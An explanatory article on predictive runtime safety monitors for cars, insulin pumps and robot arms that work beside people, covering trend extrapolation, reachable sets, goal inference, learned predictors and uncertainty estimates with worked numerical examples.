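# Predictive runtime safety monitors for AI systems that interact with people

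## What a predictive safety monitor does

A predictive runtime safety monitor is a program that runs alongside a machine, forecasts what the machine and the people around it will do next, and checks whether the predicted behavior would break a safety rule. If so, the program warns someone or changes what the machine is doing. "Runtime" means the checking happens while the system is in use, not only during design and testing. Versions of the idea exist in cars that brake for pedestrians, insulin pumps that stop delivery before a patient's blood glucose falls too low, and fighter aircraft that pull themselves out of a dive. Researchers have also begun to build such monitors for language models that act as agents.

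Predictive safety monitors are appealing because it is better to act before an accident than during one. But forecasts of human behaviour are often wrong, and some of the benefit of these devices may come from simpler things, such as a computer braking faster than a person can. How much the forecast contributes is therefore an open question for each device.

### The four-step loop

The monitor repeats four steps: observe, forecast, check and, if necessary, intervene. For example, when a car is driving along a city street and a pedestrian is walking towards the kerb, cameras and radar measure the car's speed, the pedestrian's position and pace, and the distance between car and pedestrian. From these measurements the monitor estimates where both could be over the next few seconds. It then checks whether they could come too close at any point in that time and, if so, applies the brakes. The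 cycle repeats a fraction of a second later with new measurements.

An insulin pump runs the same loop more slowly. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so many of them wear a pump that delivers it under the skin and a sensor that reads their glucose every few minutes. A common safety rule is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The monitor forecasts glucose over the next hour or so and reduces or suspends the insulin if the forecast drops below 70. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction*, point out that checking only the pump's commands is not enough. A dose that is right for a large meal is dangerous if the patient skips the meal, so the forecast has to cover the pump, the sensor, and the patient's metabolism and eating.

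Each forecast is provisional because the loop repeats. *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ma, Stankovic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a city air-quality monitor that forecasts the next three hours, checks that forecast, and makes a new three-hour forecast 30 minutes later. The monitor can be wrong about part of the horizon (how far ahead it forecasts) as long as it is right early enough for the fallback, such as braking or suspending insulin, to work.

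### Why reacting can be too late

A reactive monitor makes no forecast and responds only once the system has reached a limit. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes one for robots that share a workspace with people. The program compares the current distance, speed and contact force with fixed limits, assigns one of four risk levels, and picks the mildest response that the safety policy allows at that level, from carrying on to an emergency stop. Rashid used the proof checker Lean to prove that the program always follows its policy. The proof does not cover the choice of limits, which is up to whoever sets up the robot.

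A machine can obey a safety limit now and still be certain to break it later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the rule "do not hit the wall" because it has not hit it yet, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash. The paper therefore distinguishes the states that satisfy the rule from the smaller set of states from which the machine can keep satisfying it. A useful monitor has to act while the machine is still in the smaller set.

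The same conclusion holds for ordinary city driving, although the numbers are less extreme. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 13.9 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.3 seconds, after travelling v²/2a = 13.9² ÷ 12 ≈ 16 metres. If a human driver takes one second to respond before braking, the car covers another 14 metres, for a total of about 30 metres.

Suppose a reactive monitor brakes only when someone is in the lane less than 10 metres ahead. If a pedestrian steps out at that distance, the car will still be moving at about 31 km/h when it reaches them, even if the brakes respond instantly. To stop in time, the car has to start braking 16 metres away, which is 1.2 seconds from the crossing point at its current speed. At that moment, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s who would reach the crossing point at the same time as the car is still 1.6 metres from it, and may well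 be on the pavement. With a human driver's one-second delay, the pedestrian is 3 metres away when the driver has to decide to brake. The decision may therefore have to be made before anyone is in front of the car.

A reactive monitor could use a wider limit and brake for anyone near the road within 30 metres, but the car would then brake constantly on a busy street. The limit could also depend on speed, since stopping distance falls to a quarter when speed halves, but such a limit already includes a small forecast of the car's own motion. The line between reactive and predictive designs is therefore less clear in practice than the definitions suggest, and a fair test compares a predictive monitor with a well-tuned reactive one that has a sensible margin.

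Insulin also acts with a delay, and in one respect a worse one, because insulin already under the skin keeps entering the blood and lowering glucose after the pump stops delivering it. Insulin is slow to start working too, and Dong and colleagues cite evidence that a mealtime dose works better 15 to 30 minutes before eating. If a patient's glucose is 110 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL per minute, it reaches 70 in 20 minutes at that rate. A reactive pump that suspends delivery at 70 cannot remove the insulin it has already given, so glucose may keep falling for some time. A pump therefore needs a much longer lead time (the interval between the first alert and the predicted hazard) than a car, whose brakes directly reduce its speed.

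### How it differs from testing and from warnings

Engineers also look for dangerous behaviour before a system goes into use, either by testing it on a selection of cases or by model checking, which examines every possible run of a mathematical model of the system. A runtime monitor examines only the run that is taking place, so it can work on a system for which nobody has a full model, as Leucker and Schallhart (2008) explain in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*. They recommend it particularly where behaviour depends on an environment that no one can describe precisely in advance, which is the case on a street or in a patient's kitchen.

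The case for runtime checks has grown stronger as machines rely more on learned components. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that strong benchmark results for one model do not establish that the whole system will behave correctly, or fail safely, in conditions its developers did not foresee. They propose a runtime layer to supplement testing and verification. Hobbs and colleagues likewise caution that a runtime safeguard should not excuse an untrustworthy main controller. Someone also has to verify the monitor, but this is generally easier than verifying the main controller because the monitor only has to keep the machine safe, not do its job well.

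A warning, by contrast, leaves the action to a person. *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework*, by Kannan, Kim and colleagues, gives several reasons why an alarm may not be enough: operators may be too slow, may not understand the situation well enough to choose a response, or may lack the access to carry it out. Hobbs and colleagues recount an extreme case from May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The cockpit system issued spoken warnings and the instructor radioed three times, but the pilot could not hear them. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

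Most people who receive warnings are conscious, so this one rescue is weak evidence of how well warnings usually work. It does show that forecasting and acting are separate design choices. A monitor can forecast a hazard and only sound an alarm, or it can wait until a limit is reached and then take control. When a monitor can replace or change an unsafe action before it takes effect, engineers call it a safety filter or a shield. A trial of a predictive warning tests both the forecast and people's response to it, so a poor result could come from either.

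### A formal definition

In the most general definition, from Leucker and Schallhart, a monitor is a device that reads a finite record of what a system has done and returns a verdict. The verdict can be true, false, "inconclusive" or a probability. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, build on this kind of definition to say what makes a monitor predictive. They wrote their definition for language models and other systems whose inner workings the monitor cannot inspect, but it applies equally well to cars and pumps.

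Let h be the history so far: every input the system has received and every output it has produced. Let f be a function that takes any history and returns a value such as "violated" or "not violated". A predictive monitor with a horizon of k steps is then a function that takes h and returns a number between 0 and 1:

P(h) = Pr[ f returns "violated" now or at any of the next k steps, given h ]

Alamdari and colleagues state this more generally, for any pattern of values over those steps, not only a single violation. For the pump, h would contain the glucose readings, the doses and the meals the patient has entered. If one step lasts three minutes, a one-hour horizon is k = 20. For a car that updates ten times a second, k = 30 covers three seconds. The monitor intervenes when P(h) exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold makes it intervene earlier but also causes more false alarms.

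They also define an intervening monitor, which may change the system's next input or output as long as the change does not raise the predicted probability of a violation. An intervention that leaves this probability unchanged would meet the definition, so meeting it is not evidence that a monitor prevents harm.

The definition also doesn't specify how to obtain the probability. Alamdari and colleagues estimate it by having the language model produce several possible continuations and counting the share that break the rule. This works because a language model can be run again from the same point. A pedestrian can't be, so a car's monitor has to sample from a model of pedestrians, and its probabilities are only as good as that model. Computing power is another constraint. *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2023) says that calculating future states exactly is infeasible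 at runtime for complex models, which is why designers do most of the calculation in advance or use a simpler model.

A monitor can sometimes predict a failure without using probabilities. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) describes an inspection rover that must abort its mission if it detects hazardous radiation. Two events before the rover aborts, the monitor can conclude from a model of the rover's permitted behaviour that the mission will fail, because every remaining path in the model leads to failure. This conclusion is certain only if the rover follows the model.

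### Where the idea came from

Predictive safety monitoring grew partly out of two lines of work from the 1990s. The first, runtime verification, checks running programs against formal rules. It came partly from the MaC project of 1997 to 2002, and held its first workshop in 2001. Kannan and colleagues recall that they chose rules about the past partly to avoid uncertainty about the future. The second, a design called Simplex, pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple, trusted backup. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* as a way for factories to upgrade their software without shutting down. In one demonstration, they invited the audience to insert bugs into the program balancing an upright pendulum, and the control never became worse than before the change. Simplex already involved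 some prediction, since its monitor rejects any command that might make the system unstable, according to Sha (2008) in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Current versions still switch to the backup when the system approaches an unsafe region, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes.

Shields came later. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues designed them in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) for computer hardware too complex to verify. They were meant to correct a wrong output only when necessary and as little as possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied the method to programs that learn by trial and error. Its shield either removes unsafe actions from the learner's options beforehand or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. Work on predictive verdicts dates back to at least 2012, and Ma and colleagues later used neural networks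 that forecast a range of values instead of a single value. *Runtime Safety for AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Feng, 2025) still treats prediction and shielding as separate lines of research, though one of its projects combines them by building a shield from forecasts of where pedestrians will walk. In *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026), the observed history determines which rules apply, and the monitor then discards any predicted future that would break them.

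### Why people are harder to forecast than machines

A car's monitor can read the commands to the brakes and engine, and physics limits how quickly the car's speed can change. But the monitor has no direct access to a pedestrian's intentions. Two people can stand at the same spot on the kerb, facing the same way, one about to cross and the other waiting for a friend, and the sensors return the same data for both. Sha makes a similar point about hospital patients who control their own painkiller pumps, and classes the patient as a component that is impossible to verify.

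Ma and colleagues found that air-quality records with the same average levels for five hours diverged widely over the next five. Even a better model cannot represent that spread if it always gives one prediction for the same history, and human intentions presumably add to the spread.

People also differ from one another. Dong and colleagues used a simulator with 30 virtual diabetes patients, and their safety requirement was violated in 23% of the data for adolescents, 48% for adults and 52% for children. These percentages come from one particular set-up and are not estimates for real patients, but they suggest that a forecaster built on one group could be badly wrong about another.

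Finally, people respond to the machine. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) notes that a robot's close, fast approach can startle someone involuntarily, and that its hesitation could mean it is yielding, replanning or failing. It also warns that a safety filter that acts only at the last moment may intervene abruptly. A pedestrian who sees a car slow down may take it as an invitation to cross. A patient who learns that their insulin pump has stopped may eat something sweet and have high glucose an hour later. In both cases, the intervention changes the behaviour the monitor was trying to forecast. Once the car has braked, nobody can check whether the pedestrian would have stepped out, so it is hard to tell a correct forecast from a false alarm.

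## Forecasting the next states of machine and person

A monitor can forecast in four main ways. It can extend the recent trend, calculate everywhere a person could reach, infer what the person is trying to do, or use a model trained on recordings of similar situations. These methods need different information and fail in different ways.

### Continuing the recent trend

The simplest forecast assumes that a car or person will keep moving as they were a moment ago. It uses a short run of recent positions to predict one position for each future moment. A common version uses only the current speed. Dividing the distance to an obstacle by the speed at which the gap is closing gives the time to collision, a standard warning measure in automated driving.

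Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, extended this idea from straight lines to curves. "Black-box" means that the monitor needs no model of the machine or its controller, only a reading of the machine's state at regular intervals of τ seconds. The monitor first estimates rates of change by subtraction. If x₀ is the latest reading and x₋₁ and x₋₂ are the two before it, then

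speed ≈ (x₀ − x₋₁) / τ

acceleration ≈ (x₀ − 2x₋₁ + x₋₂) / τ²

It then puts these estimates into a Taylor polynomial, the standard formula for extending a smooth curve from its rates of change at one point. The forecast m steps ahead is

x₀ + speed × mτ + ½ × acceleration × (mτ)²

This is the second-degree version. Time to collision is the first-degree version, which leaves out the last term, and higher degrees add more terms.

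Suppose three readings 0.1 seconds apart put a car 20.00, 18.65 and 17.36 metres from a crossing. The car is approaching at about 12.9 m/s and slowing by 6 m/s². A time-to-collision estimate ignores the braking and predicts that the car will reach the crossing in 1.3 seconds. The second-degree forecast puts the car 3.6 metres short of the crossing after two seconds, which is close to the 4.1 metres at which it would stop if it kept braking at this rate. But after four seconds the same formula puts the car 13.8 metres away, as though it had reversed, because the formula doesn't account for a braking car coming to a stop.

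Henzinger and colleagues also proved a bound on the error. For a polynomial of degree l, the main part of the error is at most

B × (mτ)^(l+1) / (l+1)!

where B is the largest size that the next rate of change reaches during the forecast. A smaller part, proportional to τ, comes from estimating the rates by subtraction. For the second-degree forecast, B limits how abruptly the acceleration changes, and doubling the horizon multiplies the main term by eight. The difficulty is that B concerns the future, so someone has to assume a value for it. That may be reasonable for a heavy vehicle. A pedestrian can stop dead within a single step, which makes B very large and the bound of little use.

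Henzinger and colleagues tested their method in simulations of a one-tenth-scale racing car and a simplified F-16, with no people in them. When the racing car followed a smooth planned path, the method missed 0.1% of the unsafe moments with a half-second horizon, against 4.6% for time to collision, and gave fewer false alarms. When the car steered towards whatever space was open, its path was less smooth. The method then missed 0.7% of the unsafe moments, against 19% for time to collision, but gave about three times as many false alarms.

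### Reachable sets and the guaranteed stop

A monitor can calculate every position a person could reach in the time available, rather than predict the most likely movement. It uses the measured position of each body part and a limit on how fast that part can move. The resulting region of space, called the reachable set, grows with time.

If a robot arm needs 0.5 seconds to stop and a person's hand can move at up to 1.6 m/s, the hand can travel 0.8 metres in any direction before the arm stops. The reachable set for the hand's centre is therefore a ball with a radius of 0.8 metres. A real monitor has to add some margins. If the hand extends 0.1 metres from its centre, the camera is accurate to 2 centimetres and the image is 50 milliseconds old, the radius becomes 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.02 + 0.08 = 1.0 metre. A gripper heading straight for the hand at 1 m/s and slowing evenly travels another 0.25 metres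 while it brakes, so it has to start braking when it is 1.25 metres from the centre of the hand. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the technical specification for robots that work beside people, which also uses the person's speed, the robot's braking and reaction time, and an allowance for sensing error.

The SARA shield, a safety filter for robot arms, uses this calculation to decide whether to allow each movement. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) introduced the rule, and *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) developed it further. In each control cycle, about 6 milliseconds long, the shield takes the robot's next small planned step and adds a complete braking manoeuvre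 to it. It calculates the space the robot would sweep through during the step and the stop, and the space each part of the person's body could reach in the same time. The robot takes the step only if the two never overlap. Otherwise, it carries out the braking manoeuvre that the shield approved in the previous cycle.

Safety then follows by induction. The robot starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. If the robot has an approved stop available and the shield approves the next step, the robot moves safely and ends the step with a new approved stop. If the shield rejects the step, the robot uses the stop it already has. Either way it remains safe and has a stop available or has already stopped, so the same argument applies to every later cycle. The shield only has to predict the person's behaviour for the time the robot needs to stop.

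The proof assumes that the sensors locate the person within a known error and delay, that no part of the body approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, and that the robot follows its commands within a known tolerance. The guarantee does not cover someone who lunges at the robot or whom the camera fails to see.

A rule that forbids all contact makes a robot stop often when someone is working beside it. The 2024 version also accepts plans that could lead to contact, provided the robot would be moving too gently to injure the person. The limits depend on whether the robot could trap the body part. For an edged tool touching a hand, the shield allows 0.375 joules of kinetic energy if the hand can move away, but only 0.02 joules if the robot could pin it against the table.

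Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks, beside a stationary robot, and then simulated how much of its work the robot could have done under different safety rules. A reactive monitor with a fixed zone around the robot let it complete 6.8% of its work. Using reachable sets and allowing no contact raised this to 59%. Allowing gentle contact raised it to 82%, and distinguishing trapped from free contact raised it to 93%. In a trial with a real arm and a person working beside it, the robot completed 56% of its work under the no-contact rule and 94% under the full shield.

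Both the fixed zone and the no-contact reachable sets are provably safe under the same assumptions. In this case, the forecast lets the robot do more work than a cautious reactive monitor would, at the same level of safety. The contact tests used a force gauge and a pendulum rather than people, and no measurement exceeded its limit.

Reachable sets typically fail by becoming too large. The car in the previous section needed 2.3 seconds to stop from 50 km/h. In that time a person moving at 1.6 m/s can cover 3.7 metres, so the car would have to slow down for almost everyone on the pavement. A monitor can assume the worst about people near a robot arm that stops in half a second, but for a car in town it has to predict what they are likely to do.

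### Inferring where a person is heading

People's movements are evidence of where they want to go, and knowing where they want to go helps to predict their next movements. A monitor that uses this idea starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each. It also needs a rule that connects goals to actions. Much of this work uses the noisily rational model, in which people usually choose the action that best serves their goal but sometimes choose another. In the form used by Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, the probability that a person at position x with goal g takes action u is

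P(u | x, g) = exp(β Q(x, u, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′, g))

Q is a score for how well an action serves the goal, and the sum runs over all the actions the person could take. β sets how strongly the score affects the person's choice. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best action.

Suppose a pedestrian is walking towards a road at 1.4 m/s, and will either cross or stop at a waiting spot 1.4 metres short of an approaching car's path. Every half second they either take a 0.7-metre step forward or stand still. Let the score Q be minus the distance left to the goal after the action, in metres, and let β be 2. For someone who wants to cross, stepping forward scores 0.7 higher than standing still, so they step forward with probability e^1.4 / (e^1.4 + 1) ≈ 0.80. For someone already at the waiting spot who wants to wait, standing still scores 0.7 higher,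 so they step forward with probability of about 0.20.

The monitor also needs a starting probability. Vinkestijn and You (2026), in *GLANCE-LT*, tested predictors on dashcam recordings from Toronto, where the pedestrian crossed four seconds later in 27% of the test clips. If the pedestrian takes a step beyond the waiting spot, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of crossing by 0.80/0.20:

(0.27 / 0.73) × (0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 1.5

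Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 60%. A second step raises it to 86%.

Before reaching the waiting spot, however, the pedestrian would take the same steps under either goal, so the probability stays at 27%. In the previous section, the car had to start braking when the pedestrian was 1.6 metres from its path. At that distance, this pedestrian is still short of the waiting spot, so their walking does not yet show whether they will stop.

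Other cues appear earlier. Vinkestijn and You found that four seconds before the event, 73% of the people who went on to cross had their head turned towards the road, compared with 37% of those who didn't. Movement towards the road differed little at that point, at 38% and 30%, and the gap widened only in the last two seconds. With the same starting probability of 27%, a head turned towards the road gives odds of crossing of (0.27/0.73) × (0.73/0.37) ≈ 0.73. This raises the probability of crossing to 42%, but the person is still more likely to wait.

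To forecast positions, the monitor picks a goal at random according to these probabilities, simulates a walk towards it, and repeats this a few hundred times. The estimated risk is the share of simulated walks that end in the car's path. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan (2021) built a monitor of this kind in *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Mobile Robots using Logic-Based Bayesian Intent Inference*. At each update it moves the probabilities part of the way back towards equal, so that it can respond when someone changes their mind. On simulated routes and recordings of people walking around a room, nearly 70% of its forecasts for ten steps ahead counted as correct. That standard was lenient, since a forecast only had to give the true square of the floor grid a probability of at least 1%. In slides on the same research, *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Systems*, Sankaranarayanan concluded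 that inferring intent gives longer and more accurate forecasts than extrapolation, but listed the simplified movement model and the narrow range of goals as drawbacks.

Goal inference fails when the person's real goal, or an obstacle in their way, is missing from the model. Fisac and colleagues describe a person walking around a spill that the robot can't detect. A robot that relied too heavily on its model kept predicting a direct route and came dangerously close to the person. Their method lowers β when the person's actions are unlikely under the model, which spreads the forecast over a wider area.

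Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, ran a fast version of this approach on a real robot among up to five people. There were still near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and to people not moving as the model assumed. With several people in the room, the forecasts also filled most of the free space and made the robot too cautious, so the researchers gave almost no probability to fast movement by anyone the camera saw standing still. This probably suits a robot on patrol indoors, but it would be risky at a kerb, where it is most important to allow for a standing person suddenly setting off.

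The noisily rational model also treats every poor choice as random. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) instead builds in human limits: imprecise perception of distance, decisions made at intervals rather than continuously, and a delay before the legs respond. In such a model, someone may step out in front of a car because they misjudged its speed.

### Learned predictors

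A learned predictor takes a sequence of recent measurements and returns either a future sequence or the probability of an event. It is trained on recordings in which the outcome is known and doesn't need a list of goals. The same design can serve very different monitors. One might forecast glucose from an insulin pump's records, as Dong and colleagues' Bayesian predictor does. Another might use a driver's gaze and head position to estimate the chance that the driver will still be looking away in two seconds.

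Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, put a learned predictor of body movement inside the SARA shield. It uses two seconds of camera images to locate 13 body joints and predict their positions over the next 0.4 seconds. The predicted regions have a typical volume 7.6 times smaller than those from a worst-case speed limit of 2.0 m/s, so the robot has more room to work. But they excluded recordings in which any body part moved faster than that limit, so the comparison leaves out the sudden movements that might be hardest to predict.

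These predictors are most accurate over very short times. Among the published results that Thumm, Frei and colleagues list, the best learned predictor had an average error of 9.6 millimetres at 80 milliseconds and 57.3 millimetres at 400 milliseconds. Assuming that the person stays still gave errors of 23.8 and 88.2 millimetres, so the learned predictor's error was 60% lower at 80 milliseconds but only 35% lower at 400.

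Learned predictors typically fail under distribution shift, when situations differ from those in their training data. Vinkestijn and You trained five published crossing predictors on the Toronto recordings and tested them on a second collection from several places in North America and Europe. They scored each by the chance that it ranks a random person who crosses above a random person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At three seconds, one of the strongest scored 0.87 in Toronto and 0.44 on the second collection. Their own system, which uses a vision-language model to check cues such as head direction and traffic lights, scored 0.63 on the second collection at four seconds. That was the best result, but it is based on only 59 clips.

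A predictor can also do well for a reason that won't hold in use. When Vinkestijn and You gave their vision-language model the images and only one cue, the car's speed, it scored 0.75 in Toronto at four seconds, almost the 0.78 it scored with all seven cues. This is probably because the human driver had already started slowing for people who looked about to cross, so the predictor was partly relying on the driver's judgement. In a driverless car this cue would be circular, because the car slows only after its own software has predicted a crossing.

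### Choosing the horizon

A forecast must cover at least the time needed to detect the hazard and make the machine safe, which is about half a second for the robot arm. For cars, Vinkestijn and You estimate that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds between 30 and 70 km/h, and conclude that a vehicle must predict a crossing two to four seconds ahead. Only 14 of the 40 earlier papers they reviewed on crossing prediction tested predictions more than two seconds ahead.

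A longer horizon gives more lead time but also more false alarms. In racing-car simulations by Henzinger and colleagues, extending the horizon from half a second to one second raised the share of moments with a warning that were false alarms from 27% to 64% for cars that steered towards open space, and from 12% to 49% for cars on smooth paths. In both cases the monitor missed fewer than 1% of the unsafe moments, so a designer who looked only at missed hazards would see almost no difference between the two horizons.

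Reachable sets have a similar trade-off. Doubling the horizon doubles the distance a hand can travel and multiplies the volume it could reach by eight. The set still contains the hand as long as the hand stays within the assumed speed limit, but the robot stops more often for movements the person never makes.

Designers can also shorten the horizon they need by changing how the machine behaves. If the car in the earlier example drives at 30 km/h instead of 50, its braking time falls from 2.3 to 1.4 seconds, and the area a pedestrian could reach in that time has a radius of 2.2 metres instead of 3.7. Driving more slowly may improve safety more than a better predictor would, and it works for every pedestrian, including those whose movements the predictor would get wrong.

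### Joining the two forecasts

A collision occurs when the machine and the person are in the same place at the same time, so a monitor has to consider their forecasts together. Fisac and colleagues define the states to avoid as combinations of a robot position and a human position. *SHARP* (2021) does the same and identifies the combinations from which the robot can stay safe even if the person makes the worst possible move.

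Combining the forecasts matters most when the monitor compares possible interventions. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is 25 metres from the point where a pedestrian will cross its path, and the pedestrian will get there in 2.5 seconds. If the car keeps its speed, it reaches the point in 1.8 seconds and has cleared it by 2.1 seconds, narrowly ahead of the pedestrian. If it brakes hard, at 6 m/s², it stops 9 metres short. But if it brakes moderately, at 3.1 m/s², it arrives at the same moment as the pedestrian, still travelling at 22 km/h. A monitor that forecast only the car's current motion would miss this collision, because the braking causes it. The monitor therefore has to make a new joint forecast for each action it might take, as the SARA shield does when it checks the braking manoeuvre as well as the next step.

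Even this example assumes that the pedestrian keeps walking at the same pace whatever the car does. According to *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025), pedestrians judge a distant car mainly by the time gap, but once it is close they respond to changes in how it drives.

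## Putting numbers on uncertainty about human behaviour

A single predicted value doesn't show how wrong it might be. If an insulin pump forecasts a blood glucose level of 80 mg/dL in half an hour, the right response depends on whether the true value is likely to be between 75 and 85 or between 50 and 110. Many monitors therefore forecast a band of values at each future time step, and engineers call the series of bands a flowpipe. A band's coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside it. A very wide band has high coverage but triggers constant interventions, so designers look for the narrowest band with the coverage they need.

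### Variation and ignorance

A forecast of human behaviour can be wrong because people vary. The same person at the same kerb crosses on one day and waits on another. The forecast can also be wrong because the model has too little information, for instance because its training recordings included no wheelchair users. Statisticians call the first source of error aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) links the growing interest in this distinction to the use of machine learning where safety matters. More recordings reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, which the monitor has to allow for with a wider band around its forecast.

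One way to estimate the two separately is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. Each network predicts an average and a variance. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) explains that the mean of the predicted variances measures variation, and the variance of the predicted averages measures ignorance. Suppose five networks forecast a patient's glucose at 76, 78, 80, 82 and 84 mg/dL, each with a standard deviation of 10. The variation is 100 and the ignorance is 8, so the total variance is 108 and the overall standard deviation is 10.4. For a patient unlike anyone in the training data, the five forecasts might be 55, 65, 80, 95 and 105, each still with a standard deviation of 10. The average is still 80, but the ignorance rises to 340 and the overall standard deviation to 21.

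Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between random variation and missing information a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either depending on what the model takes as input. In the Toronto dashcam clips, for example, a head turned towards the road raised the probability of crossing from 27% to 42%, so part of what looked like random variation was missing information. A designer who labels human behaviour "random" too early may overlook a sensor that would have helped.

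### Worst-case bounds

The reachable sets described earlier use no probabilities and need no training data. Their guarantee applies to each person on each occasion, as long as the assumptions about the sensors and the person's speed hold.

The weak point of a worst-case set is the assumed speed, which somebody has to choose. Earlier versions of the SARA shield, a safety filter for robot arms, used 1.6 m/s, while the 2026 version is compared with a standard that uses 2.0 m/s. Without fixed margins, the higher speed almost doubles the volume a hand could reach in a given time (1.25³ ≈ 1.95). The set also does not depend on what the person is doing, so it is equally large for someone reaching towards the robot and someone standing still with their back to it.

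### Running a network with parts switched off

Training five networks costs five times as much as training one. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed a cheaper method. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally switch every unit back on before using the network. Gal and Ghahramani instead left dropout on and ran the same input through the network T times. Each run uses a different random selection of units and gives a slightly different answer. For a single predicted number,

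forecast = average of the T answers

variance = 1/τ + variance of the T answers

In Monte Carlo dropout, the spread of the answers represents uncertainty about the model, and the term 1/τ represents noise in the data. The training settings determine 1/τ, so it is the same for every input. Gal and Ghahramani proved that the method approximates a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model in which uncertainty about the prediction has a precise meaning.

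Suppose five runs forecast a patient's glucose at 78, 80, 84, 87 and 91 mg/dL. The average is 84 and the variance is 22. Adding a 1/τ of 64 gives a total variance of 86 and a standard deviation of 9.3. Assuming a bell curve, a 95% band extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, from 66 to 102. This band includes values below 70, which are grounds for the pump to act. The spread of the runs alone would give a band of 75 to 93, and the pump would continue as normal. The decision therefore depends on τ, a training setting that has little to do with the patient.

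In one test, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii and used them to forecast far beyond the end of the data. An ordinary network gave an absurd value with no indication that it might be wrong. With dropout left on during forecasting, the value was still absurd, but the answers varied widely between runs, which showed that it was unreliable.

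Later work found that the spread often doesn't grow enough. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the randomly thinned networks are all close variants of one solution, so their predictions tend to be similar even where a separately trained network's would differ. The method therefore tends to underestimate ignorance, particularly on unfamiliar inputs. *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025) likewise attributes overly narrow dropout bands to confidence that stays high on such inputs. The result also depends on the share of units switched off, so Dong and colleagues choose their dropout settings using a criterion from the safety rule.

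Monte Carlo dropout does not guarantee coverage. A band labelled 95% may contain the true value only 70% of the time, and the only way to find out is to compare its predictions with real outcomes.

### Adjusting trust in the human model

A monitor can also check its model of a person against what the person is doing now. The noisily rational model in the previous section has a parameter β, which sets how closely people's actions follow their supposed goal. Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how far to trust the model. Their robot keeps a list of about ten possible values of β, each with a weight, and updates the weights after every movement it observes:

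new weight of β ∝ old weight of β × probability of the observed movement under β

Suppose the monitor considers only two values, β = 0 (no trust) and β = 5 (high trust), and gives them equal weight. As before, a pedestrian with a goal ahead can step forward or stand still, and stepping forward scores 0.7 higher. The pedestrian steps forward with probability 0.97 under β = 5 and 0.5 under β = 0. If the pedestrian stands still, the weight on β = 5 falls from 50% to 5.5%. The forecast probability that the next move is a forward step drops from 74% to 53%, so the forecast spreads out. The pedestrian must then step forward five times in a row to bring the weight on β = 5 back above 50%. Trust therefore falls quickly and recovers slowly, which is safer than the reverse. Fisac and colleagues also move the weights slightly back towards equal between observations, so that old behaviour counts for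 less.

They tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, which they replayed around a simulated quadcopter, and compared it with robots that used a fixed β of 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three robots did about equally well. When people walked around a spill that the robot couldn't detect, the adaptive robot kept further away from them than the other two and reached its own goal sooner. When people headed for a goal the robot didn't know about, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster. The adaptive robot was therefore safer in one of the three situations. Since the walks were recordings, nobody could react to the robot.

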